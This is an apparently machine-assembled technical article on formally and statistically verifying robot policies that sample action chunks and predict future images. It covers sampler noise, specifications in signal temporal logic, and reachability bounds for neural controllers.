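# Verifying robot policies that generate action chunks and predicted futures

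## Robot policies that generate action chunks and predicted futures

A robot policy is the learned function that turns a robot's observations into commands. The observations may be a few measurements, such as the position and speed of a cart, or several camera images and a written instruction. The commands go to the motors, usually through a simple low-level controller. Verifying a policy means showing that the robot it controls satisfies a stated property, for example that a gripper stays out of the space around a person's hand. Researchers can prove some of these properties for small neural networks that compute one command from one measurement. Many current policies for robot arms instead randomly sample a whole sequence of commands from a learned distribution, and some also generate images of what the cameras should show a moment later.

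### One command or a sequence

A feedforward controller is a network that maps one input to one command in a single deterministic pass, $a_t = f(x_t)$. At the next time step, it receives a new state and computes again. Determinism and this step-by-step structure make proofs easier. An analyst can bound the commands that $f$ returns over a whole region of states, work out where the robot could go next, and repeat. The result encloses the reachable set, which is the set of all states the robot can be in at a given time.

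A generative policy has a probability distribution in place of the function:

$$A_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, s_t, l)$$

$o_t$ stands for the camera images, $s_t$ for the robot's readings of its own joints, $l$ for the instruction, and $A_t$ for an action chunk, a sequence of future commands that the policy generates in one call. The running example is a chunk of 112 numbers, with seven command values at each of 16 time steps. Six of the seven values place the gripper (three for position, three for orientation) and one opens or closes it. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the same quantities among a robot's state readings; as commands, these quantities specify targets or changes instead. *PrT-Flow* (2026), which presents a training method for such policies, flattens the chunk into one vector before sampling, so the example chunk is a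 single point in a 112-dimensional space.

The usual reason for the randomness is that the people who demonstrate a task for the training data do it in several distinct ways, called modes. If half of them steer the arm left around a cup and half steer it right, a network that regresses a single answer learns the average, which goes through the cup. A network that learns a distribution can keep both routes. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation, but it also cites Pan and colleagues (2026), who attribute the advantage of generative policies to the injected noise and the stepwise computation, which keep the output close to the kind of motion in the demonstrations.

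Outputting actions in chunks and sampling them are separate design choices. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that *When to Switch* (2026) uses as a test case, regresses a whole chunk without sampling. Such a policy is still a deterministic function, but with a larger output, so verifying it means handling the chunk but not sampling noise.

### One call of a flow-matching policy

Most of the policies discussed here are vision-language-action models. A large network pretrained on images and text (the backbone) reads the scene and the instruction, and a smaller network (the action head or action expert) produces the motion. The sampler, which turns noise into a chunk by applying the action head repeatedly, usually uses flow matching. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that generates 16-step chunks, as in the running example, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks.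 One call to the policy goes as follows.

1. The backbone reads the images and the instruction once. Its features, together with the robot state, form the context $c$.
2. The sampler draws 112 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, $z_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_{112})$.
3. The action head takes the current point $z_j$, the flow time $\tau_j$ and the context, and returns a velocity, which is a direction and speed in the 112-dimensional space. The sampler moves the point a short way along it:

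$$z_{j+1} = z_j + \Delta\tau \; v_\theta(z_j, \tau_j \mid c)$$

4. With four steps, $\Delta\tau = 1/4$ and the flow time takes the values 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. The endpoint $z_4$, rescaled to physical units, is the chunk.
5. The robot carries out the first eight commands, the cameras take new images, and the policy starts again with fresh noise.

Flow time measures progress from noise to action chunk, not physical time. Some papers run it from 1 down to 0 and change the signs to match. Only step 2 is random. Once the context $c$ and the draw $z_0$ are fixed, the remaining steps are deterministic, so the whole call is $A = G(c, z_0)$, where $G$ applies the action head four times.

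*Two-Stage Post-Training for Flow-Based Embodied Foundation Models* (2026) describes how the network learns the velocity field. Training blends a demonstrated chunk $a$ with a noise vector $\epsilon$ to form $z_\tau = (1-\tau)\epsilon + \tau a$, then uses a squared-error loss to teach the network to output $a - \epsilon$, the straight-line displacement from the noise to the demonstration. The network receives $z_\tau$ but not the pair that produced it. Since many pairs can produce the same $z_\tau$, the network minimizes its error by outputting the average of their displacements.

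At $\tau = 0$ the blend is pure noise and carries no information about $a$, so the ideal velocity is $\mathbb{E}[a \mid c] - \epsilon$. One full-length step from there lands on $\mathbb{E}[a \mid c]$ regardless of the noise, which is again the average chunk that goes through the cup. The sample can move towards one mode or another only in further steps, which start from a partly formed chunk.

In *Coupling Execution Horizon and Sampling Depth in Flow-Matching VLA Policies*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive the exact effect of the number of sampling steps when the true distribution of chunks is a single Gaussian. The sampled chunks have the correct mean for any number of steps, but their variance is too small. It is zero with one step and rises towards the true value as the number of steps increases. If the true variance is 1 in each dimension, their formula gives 0.25 for two steps and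 about 0.52 for four. Real chunk distributions are not Gaussian, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that a four-step sampler and a ten-step sampler with identical weights are different policies, so a proof about one does not cover the other.

The number of sampler steps also affects the robot's success rate. Yang and colleagues tested π0, a flow-matching policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on the long tasks of LIBERO. When the robot executed five commands per call, cutting the sampler steps from ten to two lowered success from 81.2% to 78.5%. With twenty commands per call, the same cut raised success from 86.9% to 90.5%. They attribute this reversal to the narrower spread of chunks produced with fewer steps, which helps when the robot has to follow one sampled chunk for a long time. The reversal did not appear with Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, where cutting the steps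 from four to two lowered success at both two and eight commands per call, though by less at eight.

Diffusion sampling, the older method, also starts from noise and applies a network repeatedly. There the network learns to predict the noise that someone has mixed into a demonstrated chunk, and the sampler removes a portion of the predicted noise at each step. In the original form it then adds a little fresh noise:

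$$z_{k-1} = \alpha_k \left( z_k - \gamma_k \, \epsilon_\theta(z_k, k \mid c) \right) + \sigma_k \xi_k, \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The index $k$ counts down to zero, and $\alpha_k$, $\gamma_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are constants from a fixed schedule. With a hundred steps and no fresh noise at the last one, sampling one chunk uses 11,200 random numbers, compared with 112 for flow matching. Deterministic variants set $\sigma_k$ to zero and need far fewer steps, so for verification they are close to flow matching.

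### How much of a chunk the robot executes

The execution horizon is the number of commands the robot carries out before the next call. It is eight in the running example. In *Rho* (2026), which describes another flow-matching policy, the operator sets the horizon at deployment, and the controller may run the full chunk or stop after a shorter prefix. Robots running the same trained network can therefore take new observations at quite different intervals.

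Action chunks save computing time but reduce feedback. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes chunking as a way to use one pass of a large model for many control steps. Yang and colleagues add that calling the policy at every step makes the motors chatter, while running a whole chunk without new observations lets tracking errors build up. While executing a chunk, the robot runs in open loop, meaning that new images do not change its actions.

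The table gives example sizes for four policies. The settings for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are the ones Yang and colleagues used on LIBERO, and the ScaleVLA row is for the same benchmark. The figures for π0.7 come from that policy's report, *π0.7* (2026).

| Policy | Parameters | Commands per chunk | Execution horizon | Sampler steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 10 | 5 or 10 | 10 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2 billion (backbone) | 16 | 8 | 4 |
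| π0.7 | about 5 billion | 50 | 15 or 25 | 5 |
| ScaleVLA | 552 billion (backbone) | 16 | 8 | 4 |

Most of the robots that run π0.7 take 50 commands a second, so 25 commands last half a second. A heavier pair of UR5e arms takes 20 a second, so the eight commands of the running example last 0.4 seconds. *Being-M0.7* (2026) describes a humanoid policy that generates 30 commands per call, which last 0.6 seconds at 50 a second.

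The sampler repeats only part of the network, so total parameter counts overstate the repeated computation. In ScaleVLA, the backbone runs once per chunk and only the action head, a 32-layer transformer, runs four times. Yu and colleagues measured a median of 216 milliseconds per chunk on four H200 processors, of which the action head took about 70. Yang and colleagues write that each sampler step needs a full pass through the backbone, but their timings for π0 (about 46 milliseconds per call plus 2.6 per step) are consistent with a design where the slowest part runs only once. In π0.7, the repeated part has 860 million parameters and runs five times, which is still a very large computation to bound.

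The robot also keeps moving while the policy computes a new chunk. The π0.7 training procedure simulates delays of up to 12 time steps, or 240 milliseconds at 50 commands a second, so that the new chunk joins smoothly onto the commands already under way. Other systems average overlapping chunks. In both cases, the motor commands depend on the earlier chunk as well as the latest observation and noise sample, so an accurate model of the control loop has to include that chunk.

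### Policies that also predict the future

A world model learns to predict future states or images from the present observation and, usually, the actions, but it does not choose those actions. A world action model (WAM) is a policy that generates both a predicted future and the actions that go with it. In *From World Models to World Action Models*, Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) sort existing designs into four groups, two of which produce a future that a person can look at.

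Write $F_t$ for the predicted images of the coming steps and, as before, $A_t$ for the chunk. In joint prediction, a single model draws the two together:

$$(F_t, A_t) \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, l)$$

The other form has two stages. A video model first draws the future, and a separate network then infers the commands that would lead from the present image to the predicted ones, a task known as inverse dynamics:

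$$F_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, l), \qquad A_t \sim q_\phi(\cdot \mid o_t, F_t)$$

In the two-stage form, the commands are derived from the predicted images, so an error in the images can pass into the commands. The joint formula does not specify which depends on the other, since the same distribution can be factored either way, so the direction depends on the network's architecture. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) blocks the action part of its model from reading the future images but lets the image part read the actions. Its predicted future is therefore a forecast of what the chunk will do, and altering it would leave the chunk unchanged. The future in a two-stage model is closer to a plan, since altering it would alter the chunk.

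π0.7 can work in nearly the two-stage way. A separate world model, which its developers built from a 14-billion-parameter image generator, draws up to three images of the near future from different cameras, and the policy takes them as an extra input. According to *π0.7*, predicting actions then becomes essentially an inverse dynamics problem. The policy also runs without the images, because only a quarter of the training examples in each batch contained them. When it does use them, the system refreshes the images every four seconds or whenever the current subtask changes. At 50 commands a second, four seconds is 200 commands, so eight or more successive chunks may depend on one predicted future while the scene moves on.

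Images are also far larger than chunks. At the resolution π0.7 uses, 448 by 448 pixels in three colours, three images contain about 1.8 million numbers, while the example chunk contains 112. Generating images is slow, so some WAMs learn to predict video during training but produce only actions on the robot. GigaWorld-Policy-0.5 can do this, with a delay of about 85 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

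Researchers disagree about whether a policy can drop future generation without performing worse. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) compared the two options with the same backbone, data and training budget. On familiar LIBERO tasks, the model that generated the future succeeded in 97.75% of trials and the one that dropped it in 96.85%. Under disturbances such as changed lighting, camera positions and layouts, the figures were 67.72% and 53.75%. Each chunk took 286.9 milliseconds with future generation and 62.0 without it.

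Their proposed remedy, Simple-WAM, keeps the slots for future images in the network but leaves them filled with noise and runs the video part once. It reached 79.5% under the same disturbances and took 74.7 milliseconds per chunk. The benefit therefore seems to come from the internal features that the video network computes and hardly at all from a finished picture, at least for the 5-billion-parameter backbone they tested. Skipping the picture saves time but makes safety checks harder, because a policy can gain from modelling the future without producing an image that anyone could compare with what happened.

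### What people mean by "verified"

Papers on robot policies use the word verification for at least three sorts of evidence, and they differ a great deal in strength.

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a stated property holds under stated assumptions. For a robot, it typically has the form "for every starting state in this set and every disturbance in that set, the robot stays out of the unsafe region until time $T$". For a generative policy, it must also specify whether it covers all noise draws, a bounded set of them, or a set of known probability. The guarantee is about a mathematical model of the robot, so it applies to the real robot only as far as the model is accurate.

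One can instead run the policy many times, count the failures, and calculate an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level. Each complete run is called a rollout. This method doesn't require looking inside the network, so it can be used even with a backbone of 552 billion parameters. But the bound applies only to the conditions from which the rollouts came, it allows for some failures, and it is loose when there are few rollouts. In a real-robot test by Yu and colleagues, ScaleVLA succeeded in plugging in a charger in nine of ten trials. If the trials were independent, an exact binomial calculation at 95% confidence rules out only failure rates above about 39%.

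The weakest form of verification is a score from a learned verifier, a classifier trained to rate whether a chunk or a predicted future can be trusted. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) cites a system called CheckVLA whose title contains the phrase "Execution-Time Verification with Action-Conditioned World Model", where "verification" means a check with a learned model while the robot works. Unlike a failure rate computed in advance, such a check can respond to the scene in front of the cameras. But the verifier is also a neural network, so it is liable to err on unfamiliar scenes just as the policy is, and a score of 0.95 does not by itself mean a 95% chance of success. Developers can test the verifier on a few hundred rollouts to get a statistical bound on how often it passes a chunk that then fails. This bound applies to conditions like those of the test and does not certify the chunk about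 to run.

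## Stating the property to be verified

"The policy is safe" is too vague to prove or refute. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) survey how engineers search for failures in safety-critical systems and define a failure as any violation of a specification, so nothing a policy does counts as a failure until it has a specification. For the running example, a usable specification might be: "From any starting position within 1 cm of home, and for every noise vector the sampler can draw, the gripper stays at least 10 cm from the person's hand for 20 seconds." Every part of that sentence is a choice, and some choices produce a claim that no current method can verify.

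### Which noise values

A claim about every value of the 112-number noise vector $z_0$ usually fails, because a Gaussian is unbounded. The sampler could in principle draw a vector whose entries are all 40, and training does not constrain the network's output for such an input. The exceptions are claims about properties that a later component enforces on every command, such as a speed limit in the low-level controller.

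Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) met the same obstacle in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, which studies networks whose weights are drawn from Gaussians. Such a network is "unsafe by default" because it has a small but non-zero probability of an unsafe output. They prove safety for a box of weights around the mean and make the policy reject any draw outside it.

The same cut-off works for sampler noise, but it removes more than one might expect. A single normal number stays within 3 standard deviations 99.73% of the time. All 112 do so together with probability

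$$0.9973^{112} \approx 0.74$$

A proof for the whole box therefore covers only about 74% of the draws. The noise for π0 on LIBERO has 1,600 dimensions, and the same box contains 1.3% of the draws. The hundred-step diffusion sampler uses 11,200 random numbers, and the box contains a fraction of about $7 \times 10^{-14}$ of the draws.

Widening the box to 4.5 standard deviations raises the probability it holds to 99.92% in the 112-dimensional case, but makes the region to bound much larger. A typical draw has length 10.6, while the corners of the wider box lie 47.6 from the centre, so most of the proof effort can go to vectors that the sampler will almost never produce. A ball of radius 12.8 holds 99.9% of the probability and excludes those corners, though a box suits methods that bound each coordinate separately.

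The developer can handle draws outside the box in two ways. One is to change the sampler so that it redraws any number beyond the cut-off, which adds almost no computation because it happens before the network runs. The claim about "every noise value" is then true, but of a slightly different policy, whose success rate should be measured again. The other is to leave the sampler unchanged and state the claim as a probability. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) does this for random weights by adding up the probabilities of several boxes that have each been proved safe. The total is a lower bound on the probability of safety, since draws outside the boxes may also be safe.

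Fixing the noise avoids the cut-off. If every call starts from the same vector $z^*$ and the sampler adds no noise later, the policy is a deterministic function of its observation. Fixing only the seed of a random number generator gives a repeatable sequence of different vectors, so a command also depends on how many calls came before it. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) ran policies with one constant vector to improve their success rates, and in 46 of 51 tasks they found a vector that beat fresh noise.

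The policy's success rate depends heavily on which vector one fixes. Patil and colleagues tried 400 vectors on a simulated block-picking task, each from 50 starting states, and success rates ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%. A real arm picked up the block 80% of the time with fresh noise, 98% of the time with one fixed vector, and in 2 out of 50 trials with another. A proof for one vector therefore doesn't cover nearby vectors, and whoever deploys the policy has to use the vector from the proof.

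The meaning of a claim that holds "with probability 99.9%" also depends on what is random, so this must be specified. The claim may mean that from every starting state, at least 99.9% of noise draws are safe, or that 99.9% of runs are safe when both the scene and the noise are random. In the second case, the robot could still fail every time from a particular cup position, as long as that position is rare. Lechner and colleagues object to probabilities of this size in general, because 99.9% is not enough for a vehicle if millions of them are on the road.

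### One chunk or the whole run

"No command in this chunk exceeds the speed limit" is a property of one output. "The gripper never touches the hand" is a property of the whole closed loop, in which each chunk changes what the cameras see next. At 20 commands a second and eight commands per call, a 20-second run takes 50 calls. If each chunk fails with probability 0.1%, independently of the others, the run fails with probability

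$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$$

or about 4.9%. To keep the run below 0.1%, each chunk would have to stay below 0.002%. The noise cut-off compounds in the same way. An unmodified sampler leaves the 4.5-standard-deviation box at least once in 50 draws with probability 3.7%.

Chunks in a real run are not independent, but if 0.1% is the correct average failure rate at every position in the run, the run's failure probability still lies between 0.1% and 5%. It is 0.1% if a single cause, such as a misread instruction, ruins all 50 chunks of one run in a thousand, and 5% if no run contains more than one failure.

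The larger danger is that the 0.1% failure rate is wrong for later chunks. *Looking Back to Move Forward* (2026), which proposes a way of ranking candidate chunks, describes how small errors accumulate and carry the robot into states that the demonstrations never covered. Suppose the failure rate is 0.1% for the first 25 chunks and 1% for the other 25. The run then fails about 24% of the time, although a test of only the opening chunks would have found the expected 0.1% rate. A more robust claim is that, from every state the robot can reach and whatever happened earlier, the next chunk fails with probability at most 0.1%. This conditional claim limits the run's failure probability to at most 4.9%, even if the chunks are not independent.

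Some run properties cannot be reduced to chunk properties. With fresh noise at each call, the arm may start around the cup on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. Every chunk is free of collisions, but the robot never gets past the cup. *Looking Back to Move Forward* makes the related point that good individual chunks are not enough, because consecutive chunks must also form a coherent trajectory.

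A run also needs an end time, unless the proof covers runs of any length. If each chunk has the same chance of failure, however small, and the chunks are independent, a failure becomes nearly certain in a long enough run. Lechner and colleagues avoid this problem by looking for a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave. This is possible only because the policy rejects draws outside the box.

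### Which inputs

The simplest input condition is a set of robot states, such as all states in which every joint angle is within 0.05 radians of its home value. Such a set suits proofs because it has few dimensions and exact boundaries. But it does not specify the camera images, so for a policy that takes images as input, the condition is incomplete without a model that links states to images.

A distribution of scenes covers natural variation, such as different lighting, cup positions and camera mountings. The claim is then about how often the policy fails on scenes from that distribution, and the failure rate can be much higher on other scenes. *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares success rates for π0.5 on two benchmarks. The policy succeeds in 97% of trials on standard LIBERO, but in only 17% to 38%, depending on the group of tasks, on LIBERO-PRO, a variant that moves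 the objects to other starting positions. Both results are valid statements about the same policy. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that the results of simulation tests depend on the sampled conditions, and that formal methods also rely on a perturbation model that someone has prescribed.

The third option is to cover every small change that an adversary could make to an image $x$, which researchers usually write as all $x'$ with

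$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

meaning that no pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$. For one colour image of 448 by 448 pixels, a change of at most one brightness level per value already allows about $3^{602{,}112}$ images. Sampling cannot cover such a set. An attack that finds a bad image refutes the claim, but an attack that finds none proves nothing. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey, call such a search for counterexamples falsification and keep it apart from verification for this reason.

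The adversarial claim does not include natural variation. Nudging the camera by a centimetre changes many pixels by large amounts, so the resulting image falls far outside the $\epsilon$ set. An image containing an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that changes a few pixels completely, also falls far outside it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also describes attacks through the instruction and through the robot's own state readings, and an image bound covers neither. It also describes backdoors, where someone plants a trigger in the training data. Tests on ordinary scenes will miss a backdoor because the trigger never appears in them. The survey lists certified robustness for whole robot trajectories as an open problem.

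### What has to hold

Collisions and joint limits are the easy part. A joint limit is an interval, and a keep-out zone around a hand is a region of space, so the property is that the state never enters a given set. Sets cannot express order or deadlines, and for those engineers use temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (**G**), "eventually" (**F**) and "until" (**U**) to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic is the version for measured quantities. Each elementary statement compares a number with a threshold, and each operator has a time window:

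$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(d \ge 0.1) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}\big(\mathrm{on}(\mathrm{cup},\mathrm{tray}) \wedge \mathrm{closed}(\mathrm{drawer})\big)$$

For the whole 20 seconds, the gripper's distance $d$ from the hand is at least 0.1 metres, and at some moment in that time the cup is on the tray and the drawer is closed. The second half follows an example in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and requires both conditions to hold at the same moment. Two separate "eventually" clauses would also accept a robot that puts the cup on the tray, takes it off again and then closes the drawer. The English instruction is ambiguous about whether that would be acceptable.

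The first half alone would be a poor specification, since an arm that never moves satisfies it if the person keeps away.

A formula of this kind also gives a margin, called robustness. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. If the gripper's closest approach to the hand is 12 cm, the first half of the formula holds with a margin of 2 cm. The margin for the whole formula is harder to interpret, because the minimum compares centimetres of clearance with whatever quantity is used to define "closed".

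The choice of what to include in the property can change the verdict. Torshizi and colleagues added constraints such as keep-out regions, orderings and waiting times to LIBERO tasks, 49 cases in all. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, completed the task in 35% of runs but did so without breaking a constraint in only 14%. With timing constraints, it completed 36% of the tasks but never kept the constraint while doing so. Their own system, which uses a conventional controller and plans motions to satisfy the formula, completed the task in 88% of runs and did so without breaking a constraint in 80%. In simulation, however, it reads the objects' positions directly from the simulator. On a real robot, a perception system has to determine whether "the cup is on the tray" is true, so checking the formula is only as reliable as that system.

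Giving the policy the formula doesn't guarantee success either. Liu and colleagues trained a policy that receives a temporal-logic formula instead of an instruction. On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark of five tasks in a row, it finished all five in 62.3% of sequences, which was better than their baselines.

"Puts the cup down gently" has no agreed formula. One engineer might limit the contact force, another might limit the speed at first touch, and a third might require that nothing spills. Temporal logic can express any of these if the sensors supply the necessary signal. But a force that is harmless to a steel mug may chip porcelain, and a slow descent can still tip a full cup. Torshizi and colleagues let their system choose only from a fixed library of predicates, which keeps every formula checkable but limits the system to tasks that someone foresaw. Manganaris and colleagues observe that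 specifications get harder to write as the system gets harder to model, and that abstract or geometrically rich concepts are hard to formalize. Extracting the formula from demonstrations does not yet solve the problem, because searching the full grammar of signal temporal logic remains intractable.

### What a predicted future has to match

When a policy also generates images of the coming steps, "the prediction is correct" can mean three things. It can mean that the images obey physics, so cups don't pass through tables and released objects fall. It can mean that the images match the actions, showing what would happen if the robot carried out this particular chunk from the present scene. Or it can mean that the images match the task, showing the instruction fulfilled.

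A predicted future that follows from the action chunk is also physically possible, but a physically possible future may not follow from the chunk. For example, the images may show the arm passing a cup on the left while the commands take it to the right. Agreement with the task is independent of both properties, since a video of a correctly placed cup can satisfy the instruction while the chunk knocks the cup over. For a safety check, the useful property is that the predicted future matches the actions, and this can only be checked for the part of the chunk that the robot executes. If a prediction covers 16 steps and the robot executes eight, the images for the remaining steps show something that never happens.

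Even then, the claim needs a tolerance, and pixels are a bad unit for it because a misplaced shadow may change thousands of them harmlessly, while a gripper drawn 2 cm from its true position changes few and may hide a collision. If the cameras can't show whether a cup is full, several futures are possible, and a sampled future that doesn't happen does not prove the model wrong. The claim would then have to be about frequencies. For example, when the model predicts a spill with probability 10%, a spill should follow about a tenth of the time.

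The table pairs the main types of claim with the evidence that each calls for.

| Claim | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|
| Every noise vector in a box and every state in a set, for one chunk | A bound on the sampler's output over the whole box and set, and a sampler that redraws noise outside the box |
| One fixed noise vector and every state in a set, for a whole run | A proof for the resulting deterministic policy together with a model of the robot and its sensors |
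| A stated probability over noise, from every state in a set | Noise regions that have passed a proof for all those states and whose probabilities add up to the stated value |
| A stated probability over scenes and noise, for a whole run | Independent complete rollouts on scenes drawn from the stated distribution, in sufficient number |
| Every small change to an image | A worst-case bound over all the changed images; a failed attack is not enough |
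| A temporal-logic formula | A measurable definition of each predicate, then a proof over all trajectories or a check of the formula on each rollout, depending on how the claim treats noise and inputs |
| A predicted future that obeys physics | Checks of stated physical rules on the predicted images, such as objects that keep their shape and do not overlap |
| A predicted future that follows from the actions | Comparison with recordings of what happened when the robot executed the same actions, within a stated tolerance |
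| A predicted future that fulfils the task | A check of the goal condition on the predicted images, with a known error rate for the checker |

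## Bounding a feedforward controller in its control loop

Several of the claims above require a bound on a network's outputs over a whole set of inputs. Tools can compute such a bound for a small feedforward controller and carry it forward through the control loop. They use an over-approximation of the reachable set, which is certain to contain every state the robot can reach and usually contains others. If the over-approximation stays out of the unsafe region, the robot does too. If it overlaps the unsafe region, the result is inconclusive, because the robot may be unable to reach any state in the overlap. Most of the effort therefore goes into keeping the over-approximation close to the true reachable set.

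### Interval and linear bounds

Take a network with one input and two ReLU units, where $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0, z)$:

$$y = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1]$$

This is the absolute value of $x$, so the true range of $y$ is $[0, 1]$. Interval propagation bounds each unit separately, getting $[0, 1]$ for both, and adds the bounds to get $[0, 2]$. But $y$ cannot reach 2, because that would require $x = 1$ in the first unit and $x = -1$ in the second. The tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes interval propagation as fast, but conservative for this reason.

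CROWN, a method from the same tutorial, bounds each unit by two straight lines. If a unit's input $z$ can range from a negative value $l$ to a positive value $u$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{relu}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

In the example, the upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which add to 1 for every $x$. With the same slope $\alpha$ in both units, the lower lines are $\alpha x$ and $-\alpha x$, which add to 0. This gives the true range, $[0, 1]$, because the bounds are still functions of $x$ when they are added, so $x$ cancels.

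The choice of slope can affect how tight the bound is. For $y = \mathrm{relu}(x) - x/2$, whose true minimum is 0, a slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of $-1/2$, while a slope of $1/2$ gives exactly 0. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without invalidating the proof.

Even with the best slopes, straight lines only approximate the network. In the first example, the lines allow $y$ to be as high as 1 at $x = 0$, where the true value is 0. Splitting the input range at 0 removes this error because each ReLU is a straight line on either side. In a larger network, every unit whose input can take both signs doubles the number of possible cases, so 30 such units can produce up to about a billion cases. Everett notes that the exact problem is NP-complete and that exact solvers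 are often too slow for networks of reasonable size.

Branch and bound avoids most of these cases. The tool first computes linear bounds for the whole problem. If they are too loose, it splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input set or by treating one ReLU's positive and negative cases separately, and bounds each part again. It discards the parts it has proved and continues with the others until none are left or it finds a counterexample. A GPU can bound many parts at once.

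### Networks checked alone

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests tools on networks outside any control loop. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs and a property of the output, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample within a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list thirteen tools and 3,618 problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks have from about 100 to 138 million parameters. The tools attempted networks of these sizes but did not necessarily prove their properties. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound.

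Parameter counts are also a poor measure of difficulty. The network with 138 million parameters is VGG16, an image classifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes VGG16 problems that range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The easiest problems have input sets with very few dimensions, however large the network is. The competition also includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but they have only five inputs, each restricted to a small range.

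Transformers, which most action heads use, are much harder to verify. The team behind α,β-CROWN supplied two for the competition and deliberately kept them small, with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, whereas ScaleVLA's action head has 32 transformer layers. The team also replaced the usual normalization layers with a simpler kind. The two networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the task is to show that the answer stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most one brightness level.

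Some tools can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox does this by sampling inputs and searching near the extremes, and its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". NNV has a statistical mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Another weakness is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while the network runs with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues write that whether a point very close to the boundary of a property counts as a counterexample can depend on the details of how the network runs. The organizers therefore fixed the software version and introduced a separate category for counterexamples that miss the output condition by at most $10^{-4}$. On a robot, requiring a few millimetres of extra clearance would normally cover errors of this size, provided someone has checked how large they are.

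### Why the set grows in a loop

To prove something about a robot's motion, a tool has to combine the network with a model of the robot, usually called the plant. The simplest procedure bounds the network's commands and then the robot's next states, one step at a time.

Suppose the state is one number $x$, the distance from a target, and the loop is

$$x' = x + u, \qquad u = -0.5x$$

The true distance halves at every step. If $x$ starts in $[-1, 1]$, the command lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. If the tool keeps only these two intervals and adds them, it gets $x' \in [-1.5, 1.5]$, while the true set is $[-0.5, 0.5]$. After ten steps, the computed set reaches $\pm 57.7$ and the true set about $\pm 0.001$.

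The error is the same as in the ReLU example. The interval sum includes $x = 1$ together with $u = 0.5$, a command the controller gives only at $x = -1$. Linear bounds avoid this error because substituting $u = -0.5x$ before computing the range gives $x' = 0.5x$.

For a real network, the upper and lower lines do not coincide. If they bound $u$ to within 0.1 of $-0.5x$, the set's radius $r$ follows $r' = 0.5r + 0.1$ and shrinks from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, approaching 0.2. This is still tight enough to prove that $|x| < 1.1$. If the loop instead multiplied distances by 1.1, the radius would grow without limit. Everett points out that linear bounds loosen as the input set grows, so in practice a growing set also widens the gap between the lines, which makes the next set larger still.

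With several state variables, the shape of the stored set causes a separate error. Suppose the initial set is a square aligned with the axes, each step rotates the state by 45 degrees, and the tool stores each result as a box aligned with the axes. After one step the square stands on its corner, so the smallest box around it is wider than the original by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. This is called the wrapping effect, and it can occur even when the bounds on the network are exact.

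### Ways to keep the set tight

One remedy is to bound several steps together. In the halving example, writing the tenth state in terms of the first gives $x_{10} = 0.5^{10} x_0$, with no intermediate box to store. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) does this for nonlinear systems by chaining one copy of the controller and the plant for every time step and propagating linear bounds through the chain. Its tool, CLIPPER, must first run the step-by-step analysis, which takes less computation, because the linear bounds on each nonlinear unit depend on the range of its input. A 50-step run contains 50 copies of the controller, so CLIPPER uses step-by-step bounds by default and bounds several steps together only where the first check fails.

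Splitting the initial set is simpler. If the tool cuts $[-1, 1]$ into ten equal cells in the halving example, even plain intervals give $[-0.6, 0.6]$ after one step, close to the true $[-0.5, 0.5]$. But each cell still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, so cutting once at the start only delays the problem. The number of cells also rises quickly with the dimension. Splitting the range of each of 12 state variables in two makes 4,096 cells, each of which needs its own analysis over the whole run.

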